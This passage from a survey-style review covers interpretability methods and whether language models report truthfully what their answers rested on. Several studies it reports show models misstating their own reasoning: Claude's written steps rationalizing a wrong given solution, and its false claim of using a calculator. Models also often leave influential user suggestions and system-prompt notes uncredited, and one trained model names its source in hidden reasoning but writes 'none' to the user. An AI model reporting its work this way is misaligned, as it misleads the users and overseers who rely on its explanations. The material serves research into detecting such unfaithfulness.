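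Liu and Chen tested whether researchers could notice when an edit to a model's activations produces the expected answer by the wrong mechanism. They added artificial pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts but could become active when someone edited the activations. For each edit that produced the expected answer, Liu and Chen switched the added pathways off. If the answer then changed, the edit had worked through those pathways.

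On the pronoun task, an edited activation's distance from natural ones was a poor warning sign that the edit worked through an added pathway. Two standard measures of this distance had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Such edits tended to look more natural at the point of the edit than the others did.

Liu and Chen got better results from the later layers. They limited each neuron, a single unit of the network, to the range it shows in normal runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The method detected the wrong mechanism with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the added pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version recovered part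 of the loss, but not in every model.

The risk was greatest when a program searched for an effective edit. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that exchanging values along it produces the expected answer. The search rewards any edit that produces that answer, so it finds shortcuts if they exist. In models with added pathways of the detectable kind, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mostly on those pathways.

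Adding pathways to a model shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits showed signs of relying on neurons outside their normal range. In one restricted search on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

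*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that an account of what a model relied on is faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model's training prepared it for those interventions. Under this rule, hiding part of a document would be a valid test only for a model trained on partly hidden documents. Most existing models would need further training to meet this condition.

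### Do the concepts in written reasoning drive the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader might treat this text as a record of how the model reached the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this assumption by comparing a run in which the model answers at once with one in which it reasons first.

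They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of features. Some features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as Chinese names or the language of examinations. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction, then

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

where b is a constant and most of the strengths are zero. The researchers identified the features active in both runs at the position of the answer. They then subtracted these shared features from the activation in the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

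Δp = P(answer | original activation) − P(answer | activation without the shared features)

A fall could mean only that any damage to the activation disturbs the model, so the researchers included several controls, which served the same purpose as placebo edits to a document.

| What the researchers removed from the direct run | Effect on the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Features active in both runs | Large fall |
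| The same number of random features active in only one of the runs | Almost none |
| The same number of random features active only in the direct run | Almost none |
| Features active only in the direct run, matched for the size of the change to the activation | Almost none |
| Shared features plus random ones active only in the direct run | Hardly more than the shared features alone |
| The same number of the strongest features in the direct run | Slightly more than the shared features |

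The size-matched control rules out the simplest objection, that the shared features matter only because removing them is a bigger edit. But removing the strongest features has about the same effect (last row), so the shared features may matter largely because they are strong, rather than because the written reasoning also activates them.

Across five models and four sets of questions, a large overlap in features poorly predicted their effect. Among examples with above-median overlap, 54 percent also had an above-median effect, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The effect also varied by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp differed by up to 0.3 between neighboring layers, so a single figure for a model could be misleading.

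A more basic limit of the test is that a high Δp does not show that the written reasoning contributed to the answer. Wang and colleagues used only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. A model could settle on an answer at once and then write a justification about the same subject, which would activate many of the same features and produce a high Δp. Some features with a large effect never appeared in the written reasoning, and some of what the models wrote had no counterpart among the most active features.

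In an earlier experiment, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied features from a run with reasoning into one without it, rather than removing them. This raised the probability of the answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The result in the larger model shows that the copied features can help a direct answer, but not that a direct answer needs them, which the removal experiment tests.

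### Attribution graphs

Patching tests one suspected step at a time, and a researcher first has to guess where to look. An attribution graph is meant to show many steps at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that the company had released in October 2024.

Researchers trained a replacement model whose features imitate the original model's neurons but are easier to interpret. The replacement doesn't replicate attention, so the researchers copied the original's attention patterns for each prompt. They also added error nodes, which make up the difference between the two models but have no known meaning. In the resulting graph, one feature's influence on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.

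One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested the steps it suggested in Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that features for the state affect the answer, although the edits may have caused unusual activity in the model. Grant and colleagues point out that some experiments in this line of work multiply a feature's strength by up to 15.

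The graphs also revealed a difference between a model's written reasoning and its computation. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the research, Claude was asked to check a proposed solution to a hard math problem. The solution was wrong, but Claude wrote out steps that led to it, and the graph indicated that it had worked backward from the solution instead of solving the problem. When it had no proposed solution, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph indicated that it had guessed.

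The backward reasoning resembles post-rationalized citation. Someone who read only the steps would have seen what looked like a check of the solution. But this is one selected case, and Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Researchers have since begun to turn such graphs into automatic detectors. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares graphs for individual sentences with the model's written reasoning. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) found that correct answers from documents tend to have deeper and better connected graphs than unfaithful answers, and trained a classifier on the difference. Like other probes, this classifier may learn to recognize correctness instead of use of the document, because a model can also recall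 a correct answer from memory.

#### Graphs that skip steps

A replacement model can reproduce the original's results without reproducing its steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, demonstrated this for the type of replacement that Lindsey and colleagues used. The researchers built a small network by hand to calculate

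(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer works out the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. The replacement gave the right output for all 16 possible inputs, but it went straight from the inputs to the final result and never used its features for the second layer. In the original network, disabling the second layer's one neuron makes the calculation impossible.

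This happens because training penalizes such replacements for having many active features, and a feature that is already active in an early layer can write to later layers with little added penalty. A shortcut can therefore incur a smaller penalty than the true sequence of steps. This might make an answer that the model worked out from a document look like one it recalled from memory.

It is less certain that this happens in real language models. In GPT-2, replacements of this type often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the answer came from the first two layers. Replacements trained to imitate one layer at a time showed neither pattern. These results fit the theory, but nobody knows the true steps these models take. One reader of the researchers' online post also objected that a case study with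 Gemma might only show that one replacement had missed a feature.

Getting the same graph repeatedly would not prove that it shows what the answer depended on. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how linear probes get their results and found that, from the early middle layers onward, the graphs for neighboring layers shared about 90 percent of their features. But a replacement model that always skipped the same step could produce equally stable graphs.

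Switching to a replacement made of transcoders may not help either, because the evidence on the quality of transcoders conflicts. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study in which they did as well as or better than sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. It also cites tests on six layers of Gemma 2 2B, in which transcoders did worse.

A more direct check is to compare a graph's predictions with what happens in the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for an image-generating model by removing one feature at a time and measuring whether the effect matches the influence shown in the graph. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from a language model's own neurons instead of replacement features. The model computes its answer as usual, so there is no replacement output that could differ from the original. But the method still simplifies the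 calculation that traces influence from the answer back to the neurons, and a tester would still have to change those neurons to confirm that the answer depended on them.

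## Can a model say correctly what its answer rested on?

A user who can't rerun a model or inspect its activations can still ask it for a source report, a statement of where its answer came from. A model could produce a plausible report without any information about how it reached the answer, just by citing a document in its context that is on the right topic. Recent studies have therefore examined both what produces source reports and how often they are right.

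### What a model keeps while it answers

Afendulev and colleagues used their one-sentence documents to study what produces source reports. After each answer, they asked the model whether its source was "context", meaning the document, or "knowledge", meaning its own. When the answer was "Paris", the models reported "context" if the document was about Paris and "knowledge" if it was about snow.

The experiments rely on the way transformers store what they have processed. For every token in every layer, the model saves two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. This store is the key-value cache. When the model processes a later token, it computes a query q for that token, compares the query with the saved keys, and adds up the saved values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best:

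information from earlier tokens = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with aᵢ proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. The cached keys and values for each word encode both the word and information from the text before it. The same question about France and the same answer "Paris" therefore leave different keys and values after the document about Paris than after the sentence about snow. Researchers can swap these keys and values without changing any words in the dialogue.

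### Three ways to produce a source report

The study compares three explanations of how a model arrives at its report:

- The model re-reads the document when it gets the source question. Changing the document after the answer should then change the report.
- The model judges its answer against its own knowledge. "Tokyo" conflicts with what it knows, so it must have come from the document. Two runs with the same answer should then produce the same report.
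- The model reads a trace that it left in the cache while answering. Copying that part of the cache into another run should then carry the report along.

The unedited runs already count against the second explanation, because "Paris" goes with "context" in some of them and "knowledge" in others.

To test the first, the researchers gave a model a document saying that the capital is Tokyo, and the model answered "Tokyo". Before asking the model where its answer came from, they deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with the part for "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." They kept the cache for the question and answer. All four models still reported "context" in every eligible run, although they could quote the replacement document. When a model had instead answered "Paris" from memory and the researchers then inserted a document stating that answer, it still reported "knowledge".

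To test the third explanation, they transplanted part of the cache between two runs with identical questions and answers:

1. The first run has the sentence about snow. The model answers "Paris" and, without any edit, would report "knowledge".
2. The second run has the document about Paris. The model answers "Paris" and would report "context".
3. The researchers copy the keys and values for the question and answer from the second run into the first. The first run still has the sentence about snow as its document.
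4. They ask for the source in the first run, and the model reports "context".

Every eligible report followed the transplanted cache, in both directions and in all four models (7 to 32 billion parameters). Copying the cache from a run with the same kind of document changed no reports. When Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the single sentences, 97.2 to 100 percent of reports followed the transplanted cache.

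The trace seems to be spread over both the question and the answer. In OLMo-3.1-32B, transplanting the question's cache alone changed 30 percent of reports from "knowledge" to "context", transplanting the answer's cache alone changed none, and transplanting both changed all of them.

In the two smaller models, the researchers also found which components of the cache mattered. They calculated directions from the average difference between runs with supporting documents and runs with irrelevant ones, using some kinds of fact, and tested these directions on other kinds. Copying only the components along these directions changed 97.9 percent of reports in OLMo-3-7B and 100 percent in Qwen3-8B. When they copied the whole question-and-answer cache but restored the original components along these directions, only 1.1 and 0 percent changed. When they instead restored components along other directions,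 chosen to account for a similar amount of the difference between runs, 100 and 94.7 percent changed.

Adding or subtracting a large enough multiple of the average difference in the values also changed the report. In runs with the document about Tokyo, the models then reported "knowledge" as the source of "Tokyo", though they could still quote the document that named it. The same kind of edit, made while the models were answering, often changed the answer. When told to follow the document, OLMo-3-7B switched to its memorized answer in 71 percent of tests and Qwen3-8B in 51 percent, compared with at most 4.1 percent for random edits of the same size. So the components that affect the report also partly influence which source the model uses.

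### What the trace may record

The researchers had kept only runs that already fitted the expected pattern, so the perfect scores for the transplants don't measure accuracy. They also used only one wording of the source question and very simple facts.

In this task, a program could give the expected report by checking whether the document mentions the capital of France. The model could make a similar check as it reads the question, and the trace could contain little more than the result. The trace would then record that evidence was available, but not that the model used it. The two differ when a model has the document about Tokyo and answers "Paris" from memory.

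Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the availability of evidence from its use by keeping the false document and changing only the instruction, so that the model followed the document in one run and its memory in the other. In Qwen3-8B, applying a direction based on this contrast changed every "context" report to "knowledge" when the document was false, and 77 percent of them when it was true. But the two runs also had different answers, such as "Tokyo" and "Paris", so the direction may partly reflect that difference. The study doesn't establish whether the trace records that evidence was available, that the model used it, or both.

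### How often are models right about user suggestions?

Zhou and colleagues measured how accurately models report what their answers depended on. They gave models questions along with a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sual." The models had to end with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". The researchers then used their removal test to decide whether the suggestion had influenced the answer. They tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one.

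Suggestions were influential in only 126 to 396 of roughly 3,400 responses per model, so a program that always wrote "none" would be right about 88 to 96 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by giving influential and non-influential cases equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ [P(credited | influential) + P(not credited | non-influential)]

| | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
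|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always writes "none" | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Program that always credits the user | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where chance is 0.50. Nine of them credited only 1 to 31 percent of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited far more, but it credited suggestions that had made no difference almost as often. In a sample of answers that credited nothing in the final line, at most 3 percent of those influenced by a suggestion disclosed the influence elsewhere in the response.

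The instruction could be part of the problem, because "depended on" is open to interpretation. The researchers gave three open models a stricter version, which asked them to name information only if their answer would have been different without it. Qwen3-8B improved slightly but still named only about a fifth of influential suggestions. Qwen3-14B did no better than before. It named 78 to 97 percent of influential suggestions, depending on the set of questions, but also 44 to 46 percent of the others.

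### Training on counterfactual answers

The removal test can also supply training data. In CREDIT, a method developed by Zhou and colleagues, a model first answers questions that come with extra information. After the removal test's four reruns, the researchers rewrite only the last line of the original response. If the information was influential, they name it there and add "I would not have given this answer without it." Otherwise they write "none". They then train the model on the corrected responses.

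| Model | Balanced accuracy on 105 test questions, before and after | On the 1,708 questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.53 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.53 → 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 0.59 → 0.79 |

The last column is the fairer comparison with the frontier models, which answered the same questions without this training. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the training examples, Qwen3-8B scored 0.50, so learning the format alone was not enough.

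A much simpler rule, crediting the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion, scored 0.94 to 0.99 on wrong suggestions because the models rarely gave those answers on their own. On correct suggestions, which a model may have given anyway, the rule scored only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen3 models, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for their own trained reports. The DeepSeek model based on Qwen rarely answered correctly without help, and for it the rule worked about as well as the training.

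The trained Qwen3-8B still made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses across six types of information. Annotators examined 50 cases in which it had failed to credit influential information and 50 in which it had credited information that made no difference. In 32 of the 50 omissions, the model presented an answer it had taken from the information as its own knowledge. For example, when asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, it named Bobby Ewing in all four reruns without a user's suggestion, but J.R. Ewing after a user suggested that name. Its last line was still "none", which gave the suggestion no credit. In 48 of the 50 false credits, the model would have given the same answer anyway. For example, it would have answered that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses without the user's suggestion, but it claimed otherwise.

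The training carried over only partly to new kinds of information. It had covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy also rose by 0.24 for answers hidden in a question's metadata and by 0.11 for users who claimed to be experts, though the gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08 with different wording. There was almost no gain for notes in the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before the user's question. With one such note, the trained model almost always followed the note's wrong answer, but it acknowledged the note's influence in only 2 percent of the cases where the note had affected its answer.

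Training Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone lowered its score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because it learned to credit either the user or nothing. Prompts with two conflicting pieces of information were difficult even after the full training. The three models tested on them scored 0.75 to 0.79, and the two Qwen3 models credited another AI's answer in only 8 or 9 percent of the cases where it had influenced theirs.

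### How a real trace can lead to a wrong report

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, with very different results. It gave the expected answer and source report in at least 92 percent of the runs with one-sentence documents. Before its extra training, it credited none of the influential user suggestions in the 105-question test. These results are compatible partly because the tasks differed, since one offered a choice between two words and the other asked for an open statement.

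The transplants show what causes a report, but a report with a real cause can still be false. A speedometer set for smaller wheels responds to the rotation of a car's wheels but shows the wrong speed. The transplants also produce false reports. In the example above, the model answered "Paris" after reading about snow, then reported that the answer came from the document.

The two studies also apply different standards. If the document states that the capital of France is Paris, Afendulev and colleagues count "context" as the correct report. Under the removal test, that document is non-influential because the model would answer "Paris" without it, so Zhou and colleagues would score the same report as a false credit. The Monopoly error is a false credit of this kind. A trace recording that a source in the context gave the answer would lead to false credits like this, because it wouldn't show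 what the model would have answered without that source.

A model might estimate this from how sure it was, and some results fit that idea. The trained Qwen3-8B sometimes falsely credited information that agreed with its answer but that it hadn't needed. It did so in 16 percent of cases when all four reruns gave the same answer, and in 40 percent when only three did. Some of these credits may have been right for the particular run. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recognize a phrase and would go with the search result, although it usually gave that answer without the search. Neither study tests whether the trace found in the transplants causes these errors.

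### Does written reasoning reveal the source?

A model's written reasoning might disclose an influence that its answer leaves out. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models often leave influential cues out of their reasoning too. In 2026, Richard Young found that open models acknowledged misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap after training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the model's reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in its final answers. In its reasoning, the model omitted 20 percent of influential suggestions and wrongly acknowledged 32 percent of the others. The original training examples often ended with the line "none", which might have taught the model to leave the final line blank. But when the researchers excluded that line from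 the training objective, the model still credited none of 52 influential suggestions in its final answers.

The version trained with CREDIT sometimes contradicted itself. When asked whom Ramón Mercader assassinated, it named Leon Trotsky in all four reruns without a hint. When a hidden tag gave Fidel Castro as the verified answer, it answered "Fidel Castro". It named the tag as its source in its reasoning but wrote "none" in the last line, which the user sees. Among responses whose reasoning contained a draft of that line, 26 percent ended with a line that contradicted the draft, compared with 2 percent before training. Someone who reads only the answer would miss the disclosure, and many commercial systems don't show users the full reasoning.

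### Is this introspection?

Source reports are part of a wider dispute about whether language models can introspect, that is, examine and report their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, by a route that doesn't pass through the model's earlier output. A model that has learned from training to call itself a transformer is accurate, but it need not have inspected anything. The model must also internally represent the state as its own before reporting it, and Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models do this.

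The main experiment tests whether a model can detect a concept added to its activations. Lindsey obtained a direction for "bread" by recording the activation after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, and named the right one.

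At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. In one failure, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", and warns that a model may invent further details, such as how the injected thought felt.

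In another experiment, which is closer to a source report, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude's reply where it didn't fit, then asked about it. Claude described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the "bread" direction into the activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. As in the cache transplants, the report depended on an earlier internal state, and changing that state made the report false.

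#### Could the input alone explain the reports?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that such results don't yet establish introspection in a strong sense. That would require the model to have privileged access, meaning that nobody could produce the same report from the input alone, and to represent something about its own processing, not merely react to it. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold could detect injections reliably without representing its own states.

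They first re-examined a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly their internal states favored memorized or contextual information. A simple classifier that received only the initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well or better. On one measure, Llama-3-70B was right 46 percent of the time and the classifier 50 percent. The comparison isn't quite even, since the model had 30 examples to learn from and the classifier had a balanced selection from about 450. Still, it shows that a model could make these predictions from the names, perhaps because the names indicate how well known a fact is.

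Singh and colleagues then extended Lindsey's injection test with a condition that changed only the prompt, telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. The models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart, even when the options included a manipulated prompt. They may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They conclude only that this kind of success doesn't prove introspection, not that models lack it.

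The same conditions help in judging source reports. In the unedited runs with one-sentence documents, anyone could predict the expected report by reading the document, so those reports don't require privileged access. After a transplant, the words no longer predict the report, so it must depend on something internal. But this doesn't show that the model represents the trace as a fact about its own processing. For user suggestions, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer could predict whether the suggestion had influenced the model, with an AUROC of 0.78 among answers that matched the suggestion. Adding the trained model's own report raised this to 0.87. The reports therefore contained information that the classifier had not found in the input, but Zhou and colleagues claim only that the reports are accurate, not that they are introspective.

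#### Looking for a shared cause

Another approach is to check whether a report and the behavior it describes come from the same internal components. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, has to choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and other features. Each character has a hidden set of weights p, and the right choice is the object x with the higher score

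U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

after rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1. The training examples contained only choices. The researchers later asked the model to state the weights, and compared these with the weights they could infer from its choices.

A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters learned to make good choices long before it could accurately report the weights behind them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with those behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on reports. Removing parts of the added training from successive layers suggested that the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier, perhaps to where existing mechanisms for putting things into words could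 use it.

The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models on one new character each, starting from these two versions. All 64 made good choices, but only the models built on the later version reported their preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every added component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate group, but on layer 49 in the other.

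This is better evidence of a link between report and behavior than accuracy alone, and the measure doesn't require anyone to understand the report. But the models that reported accurately all started from the later version and the others all started from the earlier one, so other differences between the versions could have contributed to the gap. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Atkinson and colleagues tested it on preferences that a model applies across many choices, rather than on the source of a single answer, such as whether a dose came from the leaflet.

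## What can a system not check about itself without outside help?

A model can correctly report that it took a dose from a leaflet even when the dose is wrong. Suppose the true maximum dose is 40 mg a day, but a misprinted leaflet gives 400 mg. The model answers 400 mg and cites the leaflet.

| Question | How to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer depend on the leaflet? | Change the figure and ask again | Yes, the answer changes with it |
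| Does the leaflet support the answer? | Compare the two texts | Yes, it gives 400 mg |
| Is the leaflet right? | Consult something other than the leaflet | No |

The 400 mg figure is grounded in evidence but false, like the answer "Tokyo" in the example about France. A system that only reran itself and compared the two texts would find nothing wrong.

The model may have learned the 40 mg limit in training, so a leaflet that misprints it could trigger a warning. But a correct leaflet issued after the manufacturer raised the limit would conflict with the model's training in the same way. To tell a misprint from an update, the system has to consult a source other than the leaflet and its own weights.

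### When the judge shares the error

Developers often have a model check an answer before anyone relies on it, and sometimes the judge is the model that wrote the answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much such checks help. In their setup, a solver keeps producing answers until the judge accepts one. If a is the solver's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then in the long run

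precision = at / [at + (1 − a)f]

verifier gain = precision − a

Suppose the solver is right 60 percent of the time. If a judge accepts 95 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones, 64 percent of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 90 percent of the right answers but only 30 percent of the wrong ones, that figure rises to 82 percent. A judge that shares the solver's errors accepts a high share of wrong answers, because whatever misled the solver also misleads the judge.

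The formula assumes that the solver sometimes gets each problem right. If an error persists, the judge can keep rejecting it without ever receiving a better answer.

The study covered 37 open models and nine kinds of task. Models gained least when they judged their own answers and most when a model from another family judged them. More accurate models tended to accept more of their own wrong answers. Judges also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the solver's.

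A more benign reason may partly explain the small gain: some models may have already corrected the errors they can find, which leaves few for another round of checking to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, judges could favor their own answers over those of other models. On average, this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong, which a general preference for their own output can't fully explain. Self-checking can still be useful. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), it helped several models separate right answers from wrong ones on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, better than the average probability of the answer's tokens did. Elsewhere, the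 benefit varied with the model and the wording of the prompt.

Asking another company's model avoids some of these problems, but different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard (33 percent expected by chance) and 42 percent on the other (13 percent by chance). More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement is expected, because a good test includes tempting wrong options that people would also choose more often than chance.

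When a judge has no answer key, it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The judges in this study therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked some right answers as wrong.

These agreement rates leave out how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes this by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose at least one of two models fails on ten questions, both fail on six of them, and both give the same wrong answer on three. The score is 0.3, although the models agree on half of their joint failures.

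Errors can be even more similar in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, which the paper takes as a sign that the models collectively "know" the answer. This is weak evidence, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

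A second model may be more useful for finding errors in longer work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. The study was also small, and its single author could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

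### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

The argument for self-checking is that some answers are much easier to check than to find. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a completed grid in a minute. Another example is 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver makes each letter true or false so that conditions such as "A or B or not C" all hold. With 50 letters there are about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) combinations, but checking one proposed solution takes a single pass through the conditions.

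Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more on Sudoku, 3SAT and school mathematics than on tests of general and scientific knowledge. Checking an answer on the knowledge tests takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. For example, checking the claim that a painter was born in 1874 requires information that the claim doesn't contain, whereas a completed Sudoku grid can be checked on its own. Even on the tasks that are easier to check, models gained little from judging their own answers.

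A model could instead learn which questions it can usually answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger system. They created the training labels by having each model attempt every question five times and comparing its attempts with a reference answer. A math problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

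Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models when their decisions to solve or delegate a problem matched the labels. Without this training, the models tended to overrate themselves. Training raised Qwen3-4B's macro F1 in mathematics, the average of its F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate", from 0.51 to 0.80, and the model kept its ability to solve problems. Checking agreement among five sampled answers scored almost as well, at 0.78, but required five full solutions to each problem.

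Other training methods did worse. Supervised training on the labels alone left Qwen3-4B with only 13 percent of its original performance in mathematics. A version trained on a stronger model's explanations chose to solve 82.4 percent of the problems, close to the 81.8 percent it could solve. But it often chose the wrong ones, and only 79 percent of its decisions were right, compared with the 81.8 percent it would have got right by always choosing "solve".

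Even the successful training needed reference answers, so the model learned its limits from outside feedback. Its decisions also concern what it can do in general, not whether a particular answer is right. A math problem that a model solves once in five attempts counts as solvable, although the next attempt will probably fail.

### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked what feedback an automatic error detector needs. They treat detection as a game with four elements:

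- There is a countable set of statements, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- There is a list of "languages" L₁, L₂, …, each of which contains the statements that are true in one possible world.
- The language K contains the statements that are true in the actual world. The detector doesn't know which language on the list is K.
- The set G contains the statements that the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G includes any statement outside K.

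At each step, the detector receives one true statement from K. It can then run a finite number of checks on whether a given statement belongs to a given language or to G, but it cannot check whether a statement belongs to K. It then outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. The detector succeeds if, from some step onward, all its verdicts are correct. This must hold for every choice of K and G and every order of the examples in which each true statement eventually appears.

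They proved that this is possible exactly when a learner could work out K itself from the same examples. E. Mark Gold studied that problem in 1967. Very few lists of languages allow a learner to solve it, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which ones do.

A simple case shows what goes wrong. For each number n, let there be a world in which only statements 1 to n are true, and let there also be a world in which every statement is true. The model can produce every statement. An adversary now chooses the examples:

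1. The adversary shows statement 1 over and over. Perhaps only statement 1 is true, so a successful detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates.
2. As soon as it does, the adversary shows statement 2 over and over, until the detector again guesses that the model hallucinates.
3. The adversary continues in this way with statements 3, 4 and so on.

If the detector ever stops guessing that the model hallucinates, the adversary stays with the current statement forever, and the detector fails because the later statements are false. Otherwise every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true, the model never hallucinates, and the detector has guessed wrongly infinitely many times. The detector cannot tell from the examples whether a statement that hasn't appeared is false or will appear later.

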